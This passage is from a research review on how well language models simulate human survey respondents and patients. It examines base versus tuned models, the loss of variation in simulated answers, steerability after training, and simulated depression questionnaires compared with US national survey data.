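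A base model with no information about people's views could produce much the same pattern, so it also doesn't establish that base models preserve the diversity of human opinion. This could happen if the base model gave every option an equal chance and the tuned model leaned in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

| How people answered | Even-handed base model | Its error | Tuned model | Its error |
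|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% yes, 10% no | 50/50 | 0.40 | 80/20 | 0.10 |
| 52% yes, 48% no | 50/50 | 0.02 | 65/35 | 0.13 |

The hypothetical base model does better on the divisive question even though it has no information about it. Real base models were not quite this uninformed, but many were close. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, hardly better than an even split, and the best base model scored 15.9. Part of base models' advantage on divisive questions therefore probably comes from hedging.

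Tuning raised the score in seven of the 13 pairs and lowered it in six. The gains were mostly in larger models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 13.3 to 27.6, while the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 8.8 to −12.0. The OLMo 2 models, predecessors of Olmo 3, also have scores for intermediate stages of tuning.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
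| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Scores fell after supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes and rose after DPO at two of them. This doesn't fit the common assumption that preference training causes most of the decline. Still, the 13-billion-parameter model's score changed by 30 points between two stages, which is too much to reflect only a change in how well it represents opinion. The way the researchers questioned the tuned models probably contributed.

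### Two ways of asking

Hu and colleagues gave base models a question and recorded the probability of each option as the next token (the model's output distribution). They asked the tuned models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. The study therefore compares a base model answering as a member of the group with a tuned model describing the group.

In Jang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but could not sample from it. SimBench can't detect that kind of failure in a tuned model because it scores only the model's description of the split.

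When the researchers scored several tuned models on next-token probabilities instead of stated percentages, every one did much worse, and many scored far below zero. They treat this as a check that they chose the best method for each type of model. It is also the paper's fairest evidence of how tuning affects the output distribution, because the comparison tests each model the same way before and after tuning, and it suggests that tuning does much more harm than the main results imply. However, earlier work they cite found that a tuned model's first-token probabilities don't match the answers it writes out.

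The difference in method also affects the paper's explanation of why tuning has mixed effects. Hu and colleagues separated the effect of tuning that works through lost entropy from the rest. They estimated that tuning lowers the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11, and that each additional unit of entropy is associated with a score 15.6 points higher. Multiplying the two gives the effect of lost entropy, which they put at −1.74 points. The remaining effect was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72.

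They attribute the +6.46 mainly to tuned models being better at following instructions and adopting a persona. But every tuned model in the analysis was also asked in the better way, and the calculation can't separate the effect of that from the effect of tuning. If both versions had been measured with next-token probabilities, the total might well have been negative. The split also assumes that nothing else affects both a model's entropy and its accuracy, which is doubtful for models that differ in so many ways. The estimate is more useful as a description of the trade-off than as a measurement of two causes.

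In SimBench, asking a large tuned model for percentages predicted the overall split of opinion in a group better than reading probabilities from the base models tested. Most silicon sampling instead runs a tuned model once per simulated person, so it relies on the tuned model's output distribution, which scored very poorly.

The paper's comparison with Centaur avoids the problem. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers trained on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues class it with the base models. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the original and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Unlike ordinary tuning, this training helped most on divisive questions. So further training doesn't have to reduce variety if the model is trained on choices people actually made.

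### Named groups and newer models

SimBench also uses five large surveys to test how well models match particular groups. For each question, Hu and colleagues compared a model's score for the general population with its score for a group defined by one characteristic. The table shows the average change across five leading models.

| Characteristic in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.9 |
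| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These numbers probably overstate the usual loss, because the team chose questions on which the groups differed most. Models did worst on religiosity, which demographic prompts often leave out, and best on age and gender, which those prompts nearly always include. This order is still informative, because a simulation that performs well for men and women may do badly for devout and non-religious people. The survey samples were too small to test combinations such as older Hispanic women, and the groups were not defined by illness.

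All five models were tuned, so the group results can't show whether tuning made these errors larger. It's also unclear whether tuning is part of why even the best models often did worse than an even split on questions about conspiracy theories and manipulative attitudes. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from giving such answers. That is plausible, but the matching base models' scores on those questions would be a better test.

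The newest models tested in SimBench date from April 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. No scores for later models seem to have been published. Across eight of the tested models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94), so today's models would probably do better. Giving models more computing time for reasoning made almost no difference to their SimBench scores.

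Other benchmarks have tested newer models, but on scales that cannot be converted to SimBench's. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 the top score, 44.55, on predicting people's behaviour from long records of their past behaviour. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports 64.9 for Claude Opus 5 on a collection of 23 datasets covering conversation, role play and social simulation. The paper's own 9-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate users, scored 65.7, which suggests that good simulation does not depend only on general ability.

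### Default answers and steerability

A tuned model that gives one view by default might still give another when a prompt asks for it, in which case tuning would do little harm to simulations that use persona prompts. Dierking and colleagues tested whether tuned models can do this by training models themselves, which let them control exactly what the training favoured. They distinguish a model's default, which is its answer when the prompt names no perspective, from its steerability, which is its ability to give a different view when prompted. For example, a helpful assistant might suggest a recipe with meat by default, but it should switch once the user mentions being vegan.

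The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable options each, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. Each question belongs to one of six cultural dimensions, and each option represents one end of that dimension. The team trained 12 copies of a model, one towards each end of each dimension, and held back about half of the questions for testing. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

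A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching option for both views when told to. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 on the held-back questions. The default starts at 50% because the copies were trained in opposite directions.

| Stage | Chooses the trained view by default | Follows both views on request | Recognises both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
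| After one-sided supervised training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After extra training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After the one-sided training, the model chose the trained side almost every time, even when the prompt told it to choose the other. Its default choice changed first, early in the first pass through the data, and prompts became less able to change its choice as training went on.

In the DPO runs, the default became almost completely one-sided at every setting, but steerability varied with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest. Models with the same one-sided default can therefore differ greatly in how well they follow a persona prompt, and a test without personas would not reveal the difference.

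The RLHF runs also show in practice how training amplifies a majority. The team trained some reward models on preferences that favoured one side on every question, and others on preferences that favoured it on 75% or 55% of questions. With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001, where β multiplies the penalty), the trained view became the default on 92%, 93% and 70% of questions respectively. A three-to-one majority had about the same effect as unanimity because the reward model learned the majority's rule and applied it to nearly every question. A narrow majority still shifted the default, but by less than the ideal formula would suggest for real raters split 55 to 45.

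### The recognition test

Steering may fail because the model can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but still doesn't give that answer. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one view and asked the model which of the two options expressed it. They counted a question as recognised only if the model answered correctly for both views. The model didn't recognise most of the questions on which steering failed. Only a small share were questions where it recognised the right answer but didn't choose it.

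The researchers then trained the narrowed Llama models further, using only recognition questions. Steerability returned to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. This suggests that developers could keep a chosen default without giving up steerability.

It is less clear that the models had lost the ability to recognise the other view. A model that picked options at random would recognise both views on about 25% of questions. The trained models did so on 11%, so they must usually have chosen the same option whichever view the question described. This could easily be a learned response rather than a lost ability, because the recognition questions look much like the training questions, and training had rewarded one side every time. The quick recovery also suggests that the models still had the knowledge. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the steering and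 recognition prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other.

The models' free-form answers support this reading. An AI judge rated them from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested view and 4 is neutral. When told to argue for the view opposed by training, the Llama models scored 6.3 before training and 5.1 after it. Their answers had become less convincing but still leaned towards the requested view. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the models almost never chose that view. Most simulated surveys are multiple-choice, so they may use the format in which this kind of damage is worst.

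A second experiment used American survey questions on which most members of one group, such as very liberal Democrats, disagreed with most members of another, such as very conservative Republicans. This is closer to silicon sampling, and the results were less clear. Before any extra training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The two should have moved together if the model failed to adopt views mainly because it failed to recognise them.

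These experiments show that post-training can reduce steerability, but not how much it usually does or how released models behave. Developers train on a mixture of many goals and rarely push towards one side of a value on every example. Dierking and colleagues say that they chose a one-sided signal so that they could attribute any loss of steerability to it. At least one of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was not a base model, since it had already been through OpenAI's post-training. According to Dierking and colleagues, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a wide range of tasks.

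### The missing comparison for patients

All three studies measure texts or opinions, and comparable evidence on simulated patients is hard to find. Cross-Care included base and tuned models, but it only ranked groups for each disease and did not generate patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with real people's, but it did not include both the base and tuned versions of any model.

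The results on opinions may not apply to coverage of demographic groups, because raters are more likely to notice a model's view on hierarchy than the race of an invented patient. Preference training might therefore leave an existing skew unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could make it worse if the demonstrations come from a few models that all write about the same kind of patient.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints would make it possible to find out which stage of training introduces the skew. A researcher could give every checkpoint the opening of a case report that names the disease and stops just before describing the patient, then record the probabilities of the words for each sex and race. Base and tuned models can both continue a text, so the same prompt would work for all of them. If the base model already gave a 95% probability that a patient with sarcoidosis was Black, the skew would come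 from pretraining. If that probability started near 30% and jumped after supervised fine-tuning, the researcher could next examine the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, which are also public.

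## Simulated survey respondents compared with real ones

Researchers can check simulated people directly against surveys, because the real answers already exist. They often build persona prompts from the profiles of real respondents, as Argyle and colleagues did, and compare the model's answers with those respondents' answers. Each simulated respondent then has a human counterpart, so a difference between the two sets of answers can't come from a different mix of people.

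Researchers can compare simulated and real survey answers on their average, their spread, how they vary with people's characteristics, or how well they match for each individual. Success on one doesn't imply success on the others. If half of a group rate their lives at 4 out of 10 and half at 8, a model that answers 6 for everyone gets the average right, but shows no spread and is wrong about every person.

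### Early comparisons with American surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. The answers typically run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". Total variation distance ignores that order, so the team used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N options,

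alignment = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

When the prompt named no group, each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public than any model was. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's raters included almost nobody over 65. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models, which no rater had influenced, matched older people poorly too.

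Base models best matched moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. But the tuned models were no closer to liberals than the base models were. The base model davinci scored 0.768 with very liberal Americans and 0.772 with very conservative ones, where a higher score means a closer match. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 scored lower with both groups, at 0.711 and 0.661, and the drop was larger for conservatives.

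The main reason seems to be that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four options on a scale, in that order. A model that always picks the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that splits its probability evenly scores 0.83 using no information about the group. These are close to the real scores of text-davinci-003 and ada, respectively. Ada is a small base model, yet it scored higher than the much larger davinci. The base models' good scores therefore probably come partly from spreading probability across the options, as they do in SimBench.

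Persona prompts, which tell a model which group to answer for, helped only a little. The team tried three versions and kept whichever worked best on each question. Most models' answers moved closer to those of the requested group, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups remained.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) described 7,530 respondents from the American National Election Studies to GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked it how warmly each would feel, from 0 to 100, towards groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants. The overall averages were close to those in the real survey, but the simulated answers varied much less, especially about racial and religious groups. Of the estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their feelings, 48% differed significantly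 between the real and simulated data, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had changed the model.

They also worked out what the lost variation would do to the planning of a real study. The number of people a survey needs is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / size of the effect)²

Partisans feel more warmly towards their own party than towards the other one, and this gap has grown since 2012. The growth was 7.8 points in the real data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and 12.5 points in the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Based on the real data, a survey would need about 300 people to have a 99% chance of detecting the growth, but based on the simulated data it would need only 33. The reduced spread lowers the required sample size by a factor of 3.8, and the exaggerated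 effect lowers it by a factor of 2.6.

### Group members and outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether models write like members of a group or like outsiders describing it, which multiple-choice answers can't show. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities, including Black women, Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity. Software then measured in six ways whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

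The clearest differences came from the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the effect persisted for non-binary people and people with impaired vision but mostly disappeared for White people. On annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

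In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The answer reflects how an outsider might imagine such a person, as if the disability determined their politics.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text, which rarely states its author's demographic group. Text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. White people, for example, seldom mention their own race, much as medical writers tend to leave it out when a patient is White. A further experiment supports this explanation: when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Authors' names appear with their text, so a name may be a better cue to what group members write. Using names helped less for White men and women.

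The study also found flattening, its term for too little variation within a group. All four models gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every identity and measure. The team sorted the answers into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of them. When models wrote as non-binary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while one non-binary participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 turned its answers into gibberish, and they were still less varied than people's.

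Wang and colleagues argue that flattening follows from the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. That doesn't quite follow, because this objective has no built-in tendency to produce too little variety. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, since the 100 people in a group differed in age, region, work and politics, while the model received the same one-line prompt 100 times and had to generate any such differences itself.

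One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was fine-tuned on examples without refusals or moralising, and its answers were still flatter than people's. Flattening therefore doesn't require safety training. The result is weaker evidence about tuning in general, because this wasn't a base model.

### Life satisfaction in 66 countries

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) is a much larger study that gave current models far more information about each person. It used 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey. Each profile included the person's age, sex, country, education, work, income group, recent hardship, religion, trust in institutions and sense of control over life. Six models predicted each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. The profiles left out the person's real answer and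 a closely related question about happiness.

All six models predicted higher average satisfaction for people in higher income groups, as in the real data, but they made the relationship somewhat too steep. The satisfaction scores from all six also varied too little. The table gives the average standard deviation within income groups and how steeply it changes with income.

| Source | Standard deviation | Compression | Change in relative spread per income group |
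|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | – | −0.049 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | −0.063 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | −0.075 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | −0.048 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | −0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | −0.046 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | −0.087 |

The last column shows whether the models reproduce the differences in variation between income groups. Real people's life satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the better off. To compare this pattern fairly, Powdthavee divided the spread in each income group by the average spread from the same source. If the real standard deviations in two groups were 3 and 2 and a model's were 1.5 and 1, the model would have lost half the variation but kept the pattern exactly.

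By this measure, all the models reproduced the broad pattern. In the lowest income group, the spread was 45% above average for people and 58% above average for Claude. In the seventh group, it was 15% below average for people and 17% below for Claude. Even so, every model's pattern differed significantly from the human one in a statistical test. At the top of the income scale, Claude's spread was 22% above its average, while the human spread was about average. The models also matched the direction of other differences, such as the greater variation among unemployed people and those who feel little control over their lives.

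Powdthavee then used Claude and 2,000 of the profiles to examine where this pattern came from. Increasing only the stated income raised predicted satisfaction but did not steadily reduce its spread. Deleting income from the profiles left the pattern almost unchanged. Evidently the model can reproduce the pattern without having learned that poorer people vary more, by responding to other details in real profiles, such as work and hardship. The result is therefore less reassuring when a researcher invents personas from a few demographic labels, which supply much less of that detail, or when a model invents a whole cohort and is given none.

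A model can reproduce the differences between groups correctly and still exaggerate their size relative to the variation within groups. Among real respondents, life satisfaction rises by 0.217 points with each step up in income group, or 0.10 of a standard deviation within income groups. In the models, the rise is between 0.15 and 0.30 of their own standard deviations. An analyst using only simulated data would overestimate this standardized difference by up to a factor of three.

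### Whole questionnaires and simpler competitors

Many surveys ask dozens of related questions and study how the answers relate to one another. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested how well models could simulate such answers, using a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about change at work, engagement and performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each with 11 facts such as age, education, job role and the size of the organisation. They scored the simulated answers from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced the distribution of the real answers, the correlations among them and several other properties.

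They also scored statistical methods that don't use a language model. The most informative was a Gaussian copula, which measures how often people give each answer and how strongly their answers to different questions are correlated, then generates artificial respondents with the same patterns.

| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.89 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 |
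| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Worst language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.59 |
| Average of all 37 models' answers | 0.56 |

The best model roughly tied with the copula, and which one ranks higher depends on how much weight each property gets. The comparison somewhat favors the copula, which was fitted to 163 people's answers to the same questions, while the models were given none. A researcher with no data can't fit a copula. But for a researcher with a modest human sample, the result gives little reason to expect a language model to extend that sample better than a copula, which needs much less compute.

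The models' averaged answers scored lower than any single model's because averaging removed differences between respondents. Using several models doesn't restore variety if a researcher averages their answers.

The simulated employees used less of the answer scale than real ones. The typical standard deviation across one person's answers was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. The simulated answers were also too consistent with one another. Attitudes to change had a modest indirect effect on performance through engagement in the human data, at 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the median model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven other indirect effects that were not significant among the real employees, and four of them were significant in the models' combined answers. A researcher exploring simulated data for new relationships could easily find ones that don't exist.

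The models did better on differences between groups. Changing only the job role in a profile moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and others. Changing the gender moved them by 0.06, and the real data showed no significant gender difference. This is evidence that models don't always exaggerate group differences, though the shift for job role would be larger if measured in standard deviations of the models' own answers, which varied less than people's.

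### How much compression comes from prediction

Any method that makes one best guess for each person will produce too little variation, whether or not it uses a language model. The variance of real answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within profiles

The variance in survey answers can be split into two parts. The part between profiles is the variance of the average answer for each kind of person, and the part within profiles comes from people who share a profile but answer differently. A predictor that gives the exact average answer for each profile reproduces only the part between profiles. If the profile explains a share R² of the total variance, the standard deviation of the predictions is √R² times the real one. For example, if the profile explains a quarter of the variance, the predictions have half the real spread, even though the predictor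 has made no avoidable error.

This could account for most of the compression in Powdthavee's study. Five of the six models lost 53% to 60% of the spread, which is what a perfect predictor would lose if the profiles explained 16% to 22% of the variance in life satisfaction. Powdthavee also asked the models for each person's "most likely" answer and collected only one answer per person. Two standard regression methods, trained on real answers from the survey, also compressed the spread and kept much of the pattern across income groups.

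Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, made a similar comparison with a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open-weight models five demographic facts about each person and the person's answers to 28 questions, then asked the models for that person's answers to 14 others. They also trained a logistic regression on demographics alone, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same information the language models received.

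| Method | Exact matches | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |

The ordinary methods show the same compression, and it is far worse when they use only demographics. Two of the language models kept more of the spread than the random forest did. Ku and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for simulating a population, but it may not be one, because the prompts included how the population as a whole had answered each question. The models were also less accurate than the random forest, and random errors widen the spread just as real differences do. Gemini's result on life satisfaction calls for the same caution. For the best possible predictions to vary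 that much, the profiles would have to explain 57% of the variance in answers, which seems too high for one question about a person's feelings.

The fact that the task is prediction doesn't justify all of the compression, because a language model can sample from a distribution of answers instead of giving a single best guess. If that distribution were right for each profile, sampling would restore the variance within profiles. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 30 profiles 20 times each. In the median model, about 87% of the variance was between profiles and only 13% was between repeated runs of the same profile.

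They treat this consistency as a strength, since the figure for real people who take the survey twice is 78%. But that figure compares each person with themselves, whereas 11 facts about an employee fit many different people. If those facts explained 20% of the real variance, about 80% of it should appear between repeated runs. The prompts didn't ask for the most likely answer either. The temperature of 0.7 used for many of the models would have removed some variety, but the models largely behaved as if the profile determined the answers.

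Tuning is a plausible cause of that certainty, since text-davinci-003 concentrated its probability on one option and tuning lowered entropy in SimBench. Ku and colleagues tested one part of tuning by comparing each model with a version that had its refusal behaviour removed. The spread widened in one model and narrowed in the other two, and accuracy fell or barely changed. Refusal training is only a small part of post-training, so other parts could still be causing the certainty.

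No one yet knows exactly how much of the compression each cause explains. In studies that collect one best guess per person, prediction alone could explain most of it. The lack of variety across repeated runs needs another explanation, and tuning is the leading candidate. A better estimate would require running a base model and its tuned version many times on the same profiles, with instructions that don't ask for the most likely answer.

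### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as participants who had seen each version of the material, then predicted each effect by comparing the average answers between versions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

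The correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that they did not depend on the data including reports of the experiments. Open-weight models also did well. In another 15 very large studies, each testing many treatments, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

These results are compatible with severe variance compression, because a treatment effect is a difference between two averages, and simulated participants who vary too little can still have the right averages. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that predicted every effect at twice its real size would have a correlation of 1. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Their evidence supports using a model to rank treatments, but not to estimate the size of an effect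 without first correcting the scale against human data.

Success at predicting the results of experiments doesn't carry over to predicting individuals' answers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, asked three models to predict how 100 people had answered 16 questions about gender, politics and religion in the World Values Survey. The predictions were only slightly better than random guessing. The researchers also had the models write opinions for people with different characteristics, and on half of the questions the opinions took the same side whatever the characteristics were. A model that gives everyone the same view could still correctly predict that a message will shift the average opinion.

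### Uses that survive compressed variance

Defenders of simulation mostly accept that current models have these faults, but argue that they can be fixed. According to Ku and colleagues, Anthis and colleagues list lack of diversity as one of five tractable problems for the field. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Anthis also argues that society is changing so fast that it needs tools, such as simulations, that can keep pace. To be useful for a decision, a simulation only has to match the population in the respects the decision depends on.

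The case for simulated respondents is strongest in pilot work. A team with 20 possible messages and money to test five can use a model to choose which five, because that choice depends on how the messages rank on average. A poor choice wastes some of the budget, but the human trial still decides what works. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider models good enough for a first indication of an effect's direction, although the models they tested also produced effects where the human data showed none. A predicted effect is therefore a reason to run a study, but the true effect may still be zero.

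Powdthavee suggests using simulated data to find the groups in which outcomes vary most, so that researchers know where to collect human data. For this purpose, the simulated data only has to get the relative pattern right, but the method works best with detailed profiles of real people. Simulated and real data agreed less within individual countries than across all of them together.

Researchers cannot use the variation in simulated responses to decide how many people a study needs, as the difference between 33 and 300 respondents shows, or to estimate how many people are in serious difficulty. If life satisfaction were normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.17, about 5% of people would score 3 or lower. With a standard deviation of 0.9, typical of most of the models, only about one person in 20,000 would, so a government relying on the simulation could conclude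 that almost no one needed help.

Simulated respondents may be unsuitable for testing the wording of a questionnaire, for reasons that have little to do with the spread of their answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on five changes in question design that are known to affect people, such as reversing the order of the options. No model reacted as people do to all five, and every model reacted to typing errors that don't affect people's answers. The RLHF versions of Llama 2 were generally less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that affect people, and more sensitive to the typing errors. How well a model matched human opinions did not predict how human-like its reactions were. These models are old, so the test needs repeating on newer ones, including those that match human opinions well.

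Some projects need a wide range of ideas, regardless of how common each one is. Wang and colleagues also studied this use, with tasks such as listing the possible harms of an imaginary app. Personas built from hobbies, personality types or even star signs produced at least as many distinct answers as demographic personas, without attributing views to a race or gender.

A model can also support a human study without replacing anyone in it. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, examine methods that combine a human sample with model predictions. In the simplest version, a researcher averages the predictions for a large group, then corrects that average by the mean error among the people who actually answered:

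estimate = average prediction + average of (real answer − prediction)

If the predictions are compressed or biased, the correction removes the resulting error in the average. The number of human respondents needed depends on how much of the variation between people the predictions explain. If they explain a quarter of it, a well-tuned version of the method can reduce that number by up to a quarter. If they explain almost none, the researcher needs almost as many respondents as without the predictions, but the human answers still correct the average.

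## Simulated patients and health-survey answers compared with real populations

Governments run large health surveys, so researchers can compare simulated answers about illness with real ones. Depression is the best-tested condition, because clinics, researchers and national surveys all use the same short questionnaire, the PHQ-9. Respondents report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep or tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. Doctors usually begin to consider treatment at 10. The PHQ-8 leaves out the last question, about thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum is 24.

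Keough's 2026 audit, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, is the most detailed comparison of this kind. It combined five racial categories, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 demographic profiles. Four low-cost models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7) answered the PHQ-8 and three other questionnaires as each person. Each model completed the set 30 times per profile in each of two wordings, one like a clinician's notes and one like a self-description, for a total of 28,800 responses. The prompt named the questionnaires without showing the questions, and instructed the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms for that group in the US population.

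Keough compared the simulated responses with data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that includes the PHQ-9. Because NHANES doesn't record gender identity, the comparison used only the 14,400 responses for cisgender profiles, meaning people whose gender matches their sex at birth.

### Too many mild cases and no severe ones

The simulated people averaged 6.99 points, compared with 2.98 for real adults. Scores were too high in all nine groups with a benchmark, by 2.8 to 5.5 points, and this was true of each model separately. The distribution of scores also differed in shape from that of real adults.

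| PHQ-8 total | US adults | Simulated cisgender adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5–9 (mild) | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10–19 (moderate or moderately severe) | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| 20–24 (severe) | 0.6% | 0% |

A clinic that planned its services from the simulation would expect 18.2% of people to reach the treatment threshold, when the real figure is 7.5%. It would also expect no severe cases, although a real sample of 14,400 adults would contain about 85. The models chose both ends of the answer scale less often than people in the survey did. They chose "not at all" for about a third of the questions, compared with three-quarters in the survey, and "nearly every day" for 0.9%, compared with 3.9%.

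A model can come close to the real percentage of people at or above the threshold and still get the distribution of scores wrong. DeepSeek put 9.4% of its simulated people at or above the threshold, close to the real 7.5%. But 87% of all its simulated people scored between 5 and 9, and its averages were among the most inflated of the four models.

### Gaps between groups

Keough also checked whether the simulation reproduced the differences between groups. A positive number in the table means the first group has more symptoms.

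| Comparison | Real gap in points | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

Averaged across models, the simulated Black-White gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek gave Black people slightly higher scores than White people, while Gemini and GLM gave them lower ones. Keough concludes that a researcher who checked such a cohort for racial disparities would wrongly find none.

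That warning is sound for anyone who uses the cohort as it stands, but the comparison is weaker evidence about what the models have learned. The simulated gap compares Black and White profiles with the same income, whereas the real gap includes the effect of Black Americans' lower average income. If the low-income share were 15 percentage points higher among Black adults than among White adults, and the high-income share 15 points lower, income alone would produce a gap of 0.15 × 2.02, or about 0.3 points, which is nearly all of the real gap. The same income difference would add 0.15 × 4.75, or about 0.7 points, to the simulated gap and change it from −0.13 to roughly +0.6. So the models may exaggerate the disparity once the cohort has a realistic mix of incomes. Keough acknowledges that the equal numbers in each profile don't match the population, and weighting the profiles by their real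 frequency would show whether the models exaggerate the disparity.

### When the answer changes on a repeat draw

Two responses from the same model, given the same profile and wording, fell into different severity categories about a third of the time (35% with the clinical wording and 32% with the personal one). In more than half of these cases, the two responses fell on opposite sides of the treatment threshold.

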